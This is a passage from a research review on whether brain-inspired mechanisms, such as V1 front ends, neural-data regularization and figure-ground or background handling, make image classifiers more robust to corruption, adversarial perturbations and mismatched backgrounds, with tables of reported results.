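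Tuned normalization uses nothing from the surround, because the sum includes only units at the same position. It resembles the suppression that a V1 neuron shows when a second set of stripes crosses the first inside its receptive field. The researchers also tried a version that pools over neighbouring positions, but left it out of their combined networks because its V1 scores were slightly lower. They cite earlier work by Cirincione and colleagues, where this kind of normalization made a CNN more robust to corrupted images.

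The table compares similarity to V1 on Brain-Score with accuracy in per cent. The last two columns refer to Tiny ImageNet, a smaller collection of photographs, and to copies with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths:

| Network | V1 score | ImageNet | Tiny ImageNet | Corrupted copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 0.550 | 61.3 | 74.2 | 27.8 |
| Center-surround antagonism | 0.545 | 61.0 | 73.9 | 27.7 |
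| Local receptive fields | 0.550 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 27.5 |
| Tuned normalization | 0.547 | 60.8 | 74.0 | 28.3 |
| Cortical magnification | 0.587 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 22.2 |
| All four | 0.605 | 55.1 | 69.4 | 23.1 |

Only tuned normalization improved accuracy on corrupted images, and its gain of half a percentage point is about as large as the variation between training runs. The network with all four mechanisms matched V1 best but did worse on corrupted images than the plain network. Corruption lowered the accuracy of both by about 46 points, so the combined network was no more fragile. It did worse because it was less accurate on clean images.

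The researchers removed one mechanism at a time from the combined network. Without center-surround antagonism, its V1 score was 0.605. Removing cortical magnification lowered the score to 0.555 but raised ImageNet accuracy to 60.3% and the surround-modulation component of the V1 score from 0.779 to 0.890. A network can therefore have a higher V1 score but less V1-like surround modulation, so the score is a poor guide to whether a network uses context as cortex does.

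Much of the loss in accuracy comes from assuming that the object is in the middle of the image. Averaging the combined network's outputs over five crops of each image raised its accuracy from 55.1% to 59.9%.

Adversarial training with a budget of 2/255 raised the combined network's V1 score further, to 0.629, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy to 44.8%. A plain ResNet-50 trained the same way had an ImageNet accuracy of 55.5%. Pogoncheff and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack for any of these networks, so their results do not show whether the added mechanisms make adversarial training more effective.

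### A simulated V1 at the front of a network

In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced VOneNets, which became the best-known attempt to make a CNN robust by copying cortex. They replaced the first layers of an ordinary network with a fixed model of V1. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes this stage as a bank of Gabor filters, small patches of stripes that fade towards the edges. The designers drew the filters' orientations, stripe widths and sizes at random from distributions measured in V1. Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells, which respond only when light and dark stripes fall in the right places, and half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts.

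The stage then adds random noise, because a real neuron's response varies each time it sees the same picture. In V1, the variance of the spike count is about equal to its mean. To imitate this, the model gives an activation *z* noise with a standard deviation of

√(*az* + *b*) / *a*

With the default settings of *a* = 0.35 and *b* = 0.07, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5 at an activation of 2 and 7.6 at an activation of 20.

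The V1-like stage of a VOneNet has no lateral connections, feedback connections or normalization, so a unit's surround does not affect its response. Testing a VOneNet can therefore show whether V1-like filters and noise make a network robust, but not whether contextual modulation does.

Noise protects the network by hiding small changes. If an attack shifts an activation of 20 by 2 and the noise is 7.6, even an ideal observer who saw only that activation could tell the attacked picture from the original just 55% of the time. If the attack shifts 100 such activations, each with independent noise, the observer can combine them and be right about 91% of the time. Noise therefore hides weak attacks better than strong ones, and adding more noise also makes different objects harder to tell apart.

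Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, found this overlap in trained networks. They trained classifiers to separate a network's noisy activations for a clean picture from its activations for attacked versions of the same picture, and the classifiers did worse as the attacks got weaker. Adversarially trained networks instead kept the effect of a small change small from layer to layer, whereas in VOneNets and ordinary networks it grew.

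### Do the VOneNet gains survive stronger attacks?

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the test at a budget of 8/255, sixteen times the strength at which the original comparison had favoured VOneNets. They put the V1 stage in front of a small CNN and trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Because the noise makes the gradient vary from one measurement to the next, their 20-step gradient attack averaged ten samples at every step. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

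| Network | Clean images | Under gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| V1 filters and V1-like noise | 58.7 | 9.5 |
| V1 filters, no noise | 64.4 | 0.9 |
| Random filters, V1-like noise | 68.3 | 0.1 |
| V1 filters, weak uniform noise | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| Wavelet filters, weak uniform noise | 56.3 | 20.7 |
| Ordinary CNN with adversarial training | 58.1 | 31.5 |

The full V1 stage kept some accuracy at an attack budget where an ordinary CNN keeps none, but less than a third as much as adversarial training kept. Neither the filters nor the noise worked alone. The wavelet filters are derived mathematically, without recordings from monkeys, yet they kept twice as much accuracy as the V1 stage at a similar accuracy on clean images. They also reduce each map from 32 by 32 positions to 8 by 8, so some of their advantage may come from smoothing.

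Su and Kempe conclude that the V1 stage also needs noise that grows with the activation, because it had no robustness with uniform noise. However, the uniform noise they tried with the V1 filters may have been too weak. Its standard deviation was at most 0.35, while that of the growing noise is 0.76 even at zero activation. When Dapello and colleagues matched the average strength of the two kinds of noise in an ImageNet network, the version with uniform noise was only slightly less robust.

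The results from AutoAttack are harder to interpret. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, it failed on seven networks, all of them VOneNets, and Hoak and colleagues suspected gradient masking. Su and Kempe ran a version of AutoAttack meant for networks with noise. The network with the V1 stage kept 27.6% accuracy, slightly more than the 26.2% for the adversarially trained network. But the simpler gradient attack had already reduced the network with the V1 stage to 9.5%, so AutoAttack must have missed many image changes that fool it. Since a network is only as robust as its result against the most successful attack, the similar AutoAttack scores don't show that the two networks are equally robust.

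*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) offers an explanation. Each attack in AutoAttack usually stops as soon as the network makes a mistake, which makes sense if the network always gives the same answer to the same picture. But if noise alone makes a network misclassify an unaltered picture one time in ten, the attack may stop after a chance error, with a picture that the network still gets right nine times out of ten. A better attack searches for the change that causes the most errors on average. AutoAttack can therefore overestimate the robustness of a noisy network even if its gradient is not masked.

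Dapello and colleagues present several arguments against gradient masking. They attacked the whole network, including the V1 stage, and averaged eight samples of the gradient at each of 64 steps. Taking more samples made no significant difference. Accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the allowed perturbation grew, and attacks with more steps did more damage, which suggests that the gradient was useful to the attack. They also report that VOneNets trained with noise remained more robust than ordinary networks when the noise was switched off for the attack, and they found the same in a speech recognition network. Noise that is absent during the attack cannot mask the gradient, so training with noise must have changed the later layers.

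Given these arguments, VOneNets are probably somewhat more robust than ordinary networks to very small changes, but the V1 stage is not a substitute for adversarial training. The main comparisons by Dapello and colleagues use budgets of 1/1020 and 1/255, and even at these budgets an adversarially trained network was affected least. The best classifier in Reznik and colleagues' study kept most of its ImageNet accuracy at a larger budget of 4/255.

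### What the V1 filters add on corrupted images

Ordinary image corruption allows a cleaner test of the filters, because researchers can remove the noise from the V1 stage without worrying about a masked gradient. Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, built two versions of a noise-free VOneNet. One used filters drawn from the distributions measured in monkeys, and the other used filters spread evenly over the same range of orientations, stripe widths and sizes. They trained four copies of each on Tiny ImageNet and tested them on the corrupted images.

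Both versions were less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-18 on clean images. On corrupted images, the version with monkey-like filters was 7.85% more accurate than the ResNet-18 in relative terms. The version with evenly spread filters scored 8.72% below the monkey-like one, about level with the ResNet-18. The benefit therefore came from the mixture of filters rather than from stripe-shaped filters alone.

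Barbulescu and colleagues argue that this is not simply a preference for coarse patterns. The two versions had similar numbers of filters for fine stripes, and the monkey-like version was marginally better on clean images. But similar numbers of filters can differ in how much they influence later layers. The researchers estimated this influence by multiplying the number of filters of each kind by their average activation and by the weights the next layer gave them. Filters for very fine stripes had the most influence in the evenly spread version, while filters for somewhat coarser stripes had most of the influence in the monkey-like version, so a preference for coarser patterns could still explain a good part of the gain.

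In *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions*, Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021) compared eight versions of a front end modelled on V1, each followed by a ResNet-18. The standard version and one with only coarse filters did better than a plain ResNet-18 on noisy and blurred images, but worse on images with simulated weather or digital distortions such as compression. Fine filters helped with clean images but made networks more vulnerable to noise and blur. Every version was somewhat less accurate than the plain network on clean images, and none beat it on all four groups of corruptions.

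This last result conflicts with the later study by Barbulescu and colleagues, in which the noise-free version improved on all four groups. Both studies used Tiny ImageNet and the same kind of network, and Marques worked on both, so the benefit seems to depend on details of the set-up.

Averaging the outputs of all eight versions removed the trade-off. Accuracy on corrupted images rose by 38% relative to the plain network, with no loss on clean ones. Averaging eight copies of the standard version helped less, so the variety of filters and noise levels contributed. Baidya and colleagues then trained a single noise-free VOneNet to imitate the group, and it kept a 13% gain. A plain ResNet-18 trained the same way hardly improved. The V1 filters therefore seem to add robustness that training alone did not, but they supply only local features, without contextual modulation.

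### Training a network to match mouse V1

Researchers can also train a network to represent images as a brain does, without changing its architecture. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, recorded from about 8,000 neurons at a time in the V1 of awake mice. The mice saw 5,100 greyscale photographs, most of them only once, so the responses were noisy. The researchers trained a small CNN to predict the responses and used its predictions in place of the recordings.

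They then trained a ResNet-18 to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images. At the same time, they showed it pairs of the photographs that the mice had seen and penalized it when it judged the pairs more or less similar than the simulated V1 did:

penalty = (arctanh *S*_network − arctanh *S*_V1)²

*S* is the cosine similarity between the responses to the two photographs, after subtracting the average response. Arctanh stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so differences there add more to the penalty. If a pair's similarity is 0.8 in V1 and 0.2 in the network, the penalty is (1.10 − 0.20)², or about 0.80.

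With the strongest random noise added to the test images, the ResNet trained this way was right about 50% of the time, compared with about 20% for an ordinary one. To measure adversarial robustness, the researchers searched for the smallest change that made each network misclassify an image. A larger median means a more robust network. The table gives it in steps of 1/255, for changes limited per pixel:

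| Training | Median smallest change |
|---|---|
| Classification only | 0.64 |
| With VGG-19 similarities | 0.71 |
| With shuffled V1 similarities | 0.77 |
| With V1 similarities | 0.87 |
| Adversarial training | 7.4 |

Shuffling assigns the same similarity values to the wrong pairs of photographs. The shuffled values still produced about half of the gain, so that half did not depend on how the mouse brain represents particular images. The correct similarities added the rest, but the total improvement is small compared with the effect of adversarial training. Li and colleagues write that they do not know which aspect of the neural data caused the improvement.

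In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) found that the simulated V1 similarities correlated at 0.83 with a much simpler measure, the similarity of the two photographs' pixel values. Using the pixel similarities as the training target made the network more robust to random noise but not to an attack designed on another network. They then simplified the target by assigning 1 to pairs with a pixel similarity above 0.8, −1 to pairs below −0.8, and 0 to all others.

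This target made networks about as robust as the mouse data did against random noise, the attack designed on another network, and an attack that starts with a large change and shrinks it while the answer stays wrong. Neither kind of training helped against SimBA, an attack that adjusts one pixel or one component of the image pattern at a time and keeps any change that lowers the network's confidence.

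With a target of 1, the network has to represent two nearly identical pictures in almost the same way, which makes it less sensitive to small differences in general. Most of the effect was in the earliest convolutional layer. The networks also relied more on coarse patterns and improved most on corruptions that affect fine detail. Attias and colleagues cite a similar shift towards coarse patterns in networks trained on the mouse data.

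These results make smoothing and a preference for coarse patterns the most likely explanation for the gain from mouse V1. Pixel similarity contains no direct information about which region is the figure, since the same cat in two places can produce pictures with very different pixels. The mouse is also an unlikely source of such information, since Luongo and colleagues found no consistent figure-ground signals in its visual cortex. However, Attias and colleagues did not test attacks that use the network's own gradient, so their experiments may have missed differences between the two kinds of training.

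### What monkey recordings could add

Monkey cortex is a better place to look for useful context, since even some V1 neurons are selective for border ownership. Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, trained a network to classify images and predict the responses of monkey V1 neurons at the same time. Li and colleagues argue that predicting responses constrains a network less than matching similarities does, because the final weighted sum can hide differences in how the network represents images.

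Any gain from monkey data would need the same kind of control that Attias and colleagues used for the mouse data, which was a target calculated from the pixels alone. Papale et al.'s experiments with isolated and pasted patches suggest a more specific control for context. Researchers could train one network on responses to isolated patches and another on responses to the same patches in their original photographs. Both sets of responses would reflect the V1 neurons' local preferences, including any preference for coarse patterns. If only the second network became more robust, the surroundings would be a plausible cause. Testing its units with squares and textures could show whether it had also acquired border ownership or figure-ground modulation.

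## What happens when the background changes

Figure-ground segregation should help most when a familiar object appears against a new background. Researchers measure how much classifiers depend on the background by pasting objects onto other backgrounds, removing the background, or adding noise to only one part of the image.

### Swapped backgrounds and the cost of cutting and pasting

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built the benchmark ImageNet-9 from photographs in nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and fish. They cut out each object and pasted it onto the background of another photograph, from either the same class or a random one. The background gap is the difference in a model's accuracy between these two conditions.

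An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of the objects pasted onto same-class backgrounds and 76.3% of those pasted onto random-class backgrounds. Of the total loss of 19.9 percentage points, 13.9 appeared with same-class backgrounds, partly because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges, and only the remaining 6.0 came from changing the background's class. Comparing only the original photographs with the random-class versions would therefore exaggerate the effect of background class more than threefold.

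Average accuracy also understates the effect of the worst backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found a background that made a standard network predict the background's class. Training on images with random-class backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points and nearly closed the gap, but somewhat lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs. Adversarial training did not help, which fits Moayeri and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained networks rely more on backgrounds.

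Networks trained on backgrounds alone, with a blank box in place of the object, classified 40% to 50% of photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. A little of this accuracy may still come from the object, since the size of the box is a clue to what was in it.

Removal experiments are hard to compare because the drop in accuracy depends on how much useful information is removed as well as on what the network relies on. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that CNNs seemed to rely more on shape than on texture, but that this reversed when removing either one reduced the differences between categories by the same amount. The same problem arises in comparisons of removing an object with removing its background.

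Adding noise to an image leaves both the object and the background in place. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) compares the harm from noise on each. Its measure, relative foreground sensitivity, adjusts for a network's general resistance to noise, because a network that hardly reacts to noise can show only a small difference between the two. For some photographs, noise on the background harmed highly accurate networks more than noise on the object did.

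### Accuracy falls gradually as the scene becomes less related

Some wrong backgrounds suit an object better than others. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, graded the mismatch using the final layer of ordinary classifiers, which holds a list of weights for each class. Classes that look alike tend to have similar lists, so the researchers defined the distance between two classes as

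*D* = 1 − cos(*u*, *v*)

Here *u* and *v* are the two lists, and cos is their cosine similarity. The researchers put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. They then erased the objects from 1,137 photographs, filled in the holes and pasted in objects from 918 classes. Each new image's mismatch was the distance between the classes of the new and old objects.

Accuracy fell steadily in all 35 networks tested as the mismatch between object and background grew, dropping by 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest pairs to the most distant. The networks included CNNs, vision transformers and versions of CLIP. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for the object's size and position and for differences between individual objects and backgrounds.

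The steady decline in accuracy depended on how distance was defined. Distances based on word meanings gave differently shaped curves, so the decline applies to classes that look different to a classifier, which are not necessarily objects that people would find out of place. As the mismatch grew, accuracy mostly fell in natural scenes but more often rose in scenes of human surroundings, for reasons that Bersch and colleagues could not establish.

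Large vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, have similar trouble. *ORIC* (2025) tested 20 of them and found that recognizing objects in incongruous surroundings was a key weakness.

### People and monkeys use the scene too

Backgrounds affect primates too. In an experiment with 309 people and two trained macaques, objects such as bears, cars and chairs appeared in their original scene, in a wrong scene, on plain grey or with other changes. Wrong scenes lowered accuracy by up to 13% in people and 10.4% in monkeys.

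Artificial networks reproduced the average difficulty of the different changes, but so did a simple classifier that used only the raw pixels, so this match is weak evidence of primate-like processing. For individual images, the networks explained at most 70% of the variation in accuracy that people and monkeys shared. Recordings from IT in two monkeys that had not learned the task did not fully explain the trained monkeys' choices, though the researchers had only 122 reliable recording sites.

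A network that discarded the background completely would thus be less like a primate than one that used it in moderation. The practical aim is a network that uses the background when it helps but can still recognize the object when the background is misleading.

### Can depth replace segmentation?

Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020) argue in *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation* that a deep enough CNN can separate objects from backgrounds without a dedicated mechanism. They placed objects from 27 categories on a white background, in a scene that suited the object, or in one that didn't. Forty people saw each picture for 32 ms, followed by a pattern that interrupted further processing. The participants did best with white backgrounds and worst with scenes that didn't suit the object.

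The researchers tested seven versions of ResNet with between 6 and 152 layers. All did better with fitting scenes than with unfitting ones, but the difference shrank with depth. The shallowest network also did better with fitting scenes than on a white background, so it was using the scene as evidence. Adding noise to the background improved accuracy in unfitting scenes.

In another test, the researchers slid a grey patch across each picture and measured how much the score for the correct class fell. Covering the background affected the score less in deeper networks. Shallow networks also gained more from training on objects without backgrounds, possibly because depth had already given the deeper networks part of the benefit.

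Seijdel and colleagues suggest that the brain could get the same benefit from recurrence, because a network that applies one layer ten times performs the same computation as a feedforward network with ten identical layers. In line with this, the recurrent network CORnet-S handled unfitting scenes better than the feedforward CORnet-Z, but the two also differ in depth and number of parameters.

These experiments show that deeper CNNs depend less on the background, but they do not show that the networks do this by segregating figure from ground. A deep network could learn object features good enough to outweigh the background's features without representing which region is figure and which is ground. The researchers infer segregation from the background's small influence, so they cannot also use that influence as evidence that segregation makes networks robust.

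### Background before category in EEG and CNNs

In *Human visual cortex and deep convolutional neural network care deeply about object background*, Loke, Seijdel and colleagues (2023) recorded EEG from 62 people who saw the same objects with and without backgrounds. The backgrounds were scrambled images of varying complexity. The researchers measured how much the brain responses differed between every pair of pictures, then checked whether these differences reflected the presence of a background, its complexity or the object's category.

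The presence of a background affected the responses from 87 ms, and its complexity affected them from 91 ms. Category affected them only from 110 ms, and much less strongly. AlexNet, VGG-16 and two ResNets showed a similar order across their layers, with background dominating the early layers and category emerging later. In AlexNet, the shallowest of the four, even the output layer grouped pictures by background.

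The layers that best matched the EEG signal were the ones that most clearly separated pictures by background. A CNN can therefore predict brain activity well for reasons that have little to do with recognizing objects. The same may be true of Baghel and colleagues' comparison, where the best layers were also fairly early.

Loke and colleagues use "segmentation" for the difference between pictures with and without a background. But a network can detect a background without separating it from the object, and even untrained networks with random weights distinguished the two kinds of picture. This difference lasted until near the output in the untrained networks but faded in the trained ones as category information grew. The fading is better evidence of an ability to discount backgrounds than the strong early signal is.

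### Cropping to the object before classification

The most direct intervention is to remove the background before the network classifies the image. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) used a detector to find likely objects, whatever their class, and gave the cropped objects to existing classifiers. They also combined the crop's answer with the answer for the whole image, choosing the crop's answer only if

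*w*_crop × *p*_crop > *w*_max × *p*_whole

Here *w*_crop is the detector's confidence that the crop contains an object, and *w*_max is its highest confidence for any crop in the image. The two values of *p* are the classifier's confidence in its answers. If the chosen crop is also the one with the highest detector confidence, the final answer is the one with the higher *p*.

The table gives the accuracy (%) of a CNN (ConvNeXt) and a vision-language model (SigLIP 2). Hard ImageNet contains classes that are strongly linked to their usual backgrounds. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that networks tend to misclassify, and ObjectNet shows objects with unusual backgrounds, viewpoints and rotations.

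| Test images | ConvNeXt, whole image | ConvNeXt, object crop | ConvNeXt, combined | SigLIP 2, whole image | SigLIP 2, object crop | SigLIP 2, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3 | 76.4 | 81.3 | 74.4 | 57.3 | 73.1 |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.4 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4 | 30.0 | 25.6 | 60.9 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
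| ObjectNet | 25.7 | 39.3 | 37.9 | 60.7 | 59.4 | 64.0 |

Cropping to the object helped ConvNeXt most on the unusual photographs, but it also enlarges the object. As a control, Janouskova and colleagues cropped each image to its centre without locating the object. This raised ConvNeXt's accuracy on ObjectNet to 37.5%, so most of the gain from object cropping there probably comes from the enlargement. On ImageNet-A, the centre crop reached only 13.8%, and finding the object made a much larger difference.

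When SigLIP 2 was given only the crop, its accuracy fell by about five points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 17 on Hard ImageNet. Some of this loss came from crops of the wrong object. When the researchers gave the detector the class to look for, the combined method beat the whole-image classifier on Hard ImageNet.

Background can also carry information about the object. For fungi species, which often grow in particular habitats, a ConvNeXt trained on cropped images reached 45.0%, compared with 47.6% for one that used whole images.

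A network can also learn to produce its own mask. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) reports that such a network classified ImageNet photographs with swapped backgrounds more accurately when the images were masked.

### Using masks only during training

Roder and Schweighofer cut objects out of the training images and paste them onto randomly chosen backgrounds, so that the scene no longer predicts the class. They do this rather than remove backgrounds at test time, because removal takes extra computation and needs a reliable way to find the object in every new image.

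Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, leave the training images alone and change the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. In a ResNet, the score for each class is a sum of contributions from the positions in the last convolutional layer. Let *cᵢ* be the amount by which position *i* favours the correct class over a wrong one. With two classes, the ordinary loss is

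loss = log(1 + e^(−Σ *cᵢ*))

Setpal and Liu change the sign of the background's contributions and use their absolute values:

new loss = log(1 + e^(−Σ_object *cᵢ* + Σ_background |*cᵢ*|))

Suppose a picture shows a waterbird on a lake, and the bird contributes 2 towards the correct answer. If the water contributes nothing, the ordinary loss and the new loss are both 0.13. If the water contributes 1, the ordinary loss falls to 0.05 and the new loss rises to 0.31, so training with the ordinary loss encourages the network to use the water, while training with the new loss discourages it.

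They compared this with ordinary training and with training on images whose backgrounds they had blanked out. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 in per cent, using the version with the finer grid in the last layer. ImageNet-BG consists of ImageNet photographs with new backgrounds:

| Training | Waterbirds, usual background | Waterbirds, other background | ImageNet | ImageNet-BG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
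| Ordinary | 98.5 | 38.4 | 82.3 | 74.7 |
| Backgrounds blanked out | 92.3 | 64.4 | 80.7 | 75.5 |
| New loss | 94.4 | 79.1 | 81.3 | 76.8 |

The network with the new loss needs no mask at test time, so it must have learned to tell objects from backgrounds well enough to rely more on the object. Training networks on images with blanked-out backgrounds helped less, perhaps because they never had to learn to ignore a real background.

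The benefit depends greatly on the training images. On ImageNet-BG, the new loss cut the background's share of the contributions from 28.3% to 9.3%, but accuracy rose by only 2.1 points. On Waterbirds, the share fell from 58.8% to 9.5% and accuracy on the other background rose by 40.7 points. The background predicts the class perfectly in the Waterbirds training set, whereas ImageNet's backgrounds are much more varied.

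This is good causal evidence that reducing the background's influence makes a CNN more robust to new backgrounds. The measured shares may understate that influence, because each position in the last layer draws on a large window of the image. A position that Setpal and Liu count as part of the bird can therefore also carry information about the water around the bird.

A network can find an object and still mislabel it. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) examines networks that outline and label objects after training on images in which background and class usually go together. In one test, the researchers used the correct outline of each object to replace the background with a uniform fill. Label errors could still increase when background and class had been more strongly linked in training. The training had apparently made the networks worse at telling the objects themselves apart, and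 a perfect mask at test time cannot repair that.

### Does better figure-ground information go with smaller losses?

Bersch and colleagues provide the closest link between what a vision transformer represents and its errors on new backgrounds. They analysed 75,000 of their pasted images in ViT-B/16, which classifies each image from its summary token. They applied the network's final classifier to each patch to see which class that patch supported.

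In some errors, many patches supported the correct object, but the network gave another answer and typically ranked the correct class second. The summary token moved towards the correct class along with the patches through the second-to-last layer. In the last layer, the patches' support for the object kept growing, but the summary token's closeness to the correct class fell from about 48% to 23%.

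The researchers then wrote a rule for close decisions. The rule switches to the network's second choice if the patches supporting that choice form a more compact cluster than those supporting the first. It corrected 4,277 of these errors but made 456 correct answers wrong. Together with some other corrections, the rule raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. The researchers chose its settings on the same images, so the gain might be smaller on new images, although the same settings also improved four other transformers.

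In most of the extra errors at large mismatches, however, few patches supported the object at all, so combining the patches better would not correct them. The analysis also measures evidence for a class, not figure-ground information. A patch can support "dog" without the network representing whether the patch belongs to the figure or the ground.

Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *LeVLJEPA*, provide a small comparison of segmentation with robustness. They trained three copies of one transformer architecture on the same images and captions with different objectives. To test segmentation, they trained a linear layer to label each patch of the ADE20K scenes and measured the overlap with the correct regions. They also tested the networks on ImageNet-9. All values are in per cent except the background gap, calculated here from their accuracies, which is in percentage points:

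| Objective | Segmentation overlap | Original photographs | Same-class background | Random-class background | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE (used by CLIP) | 20.90 | 95.98 | 89.41 | 77.31 | 12.10 |
| SigLIP | 19.24 | 96.44 | 89.41 | 78.35 | 11.06 |
| LeVLJEPA | 23.15 | 96.96 | 91.01 | 79.75 | 11.26 |

Of the three networks, LeVLJEPA was best at segmentation and lost the least accuracy when the original backgrounds were replaced with ones from random classes. Kuhn and colleagues see this as consistent with a more object-focused representation. But the background gap, which accounts for the effects of cutting and pasting, was smallest for SigLIP, the weakest at segmentation. Three networks are too few to establish a relation between segmentation and robustness in either direction, and labelling regions such as sky or wall is a different task from separating figure from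 ground.

No published study appears to compare figure-ground decoding with accuracy on new backgrounds across many networks. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* reports decoding results for 25 networks, and Bersch and colleagues report accuracy on new backgrounds for 35, including some from the same model families. Researchers could run both tests on one set of networks and compare networks with similar ordinary accuracy.

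Even a strong correlation would not show that the networks use the information a probe can decode. A causal test could remove the figure-ground signal from a middle layer and, as a control in a separate run, remove an equally large but unrelated part of the activations. If the signal protects against misleading backgrounds, removing it should lower accuracy more on random-class backgrounds than on same-class ones. Repeating the test on adversarially altered images would show whether the signal also protects against attacks, which the masking experiments described here did not measure.
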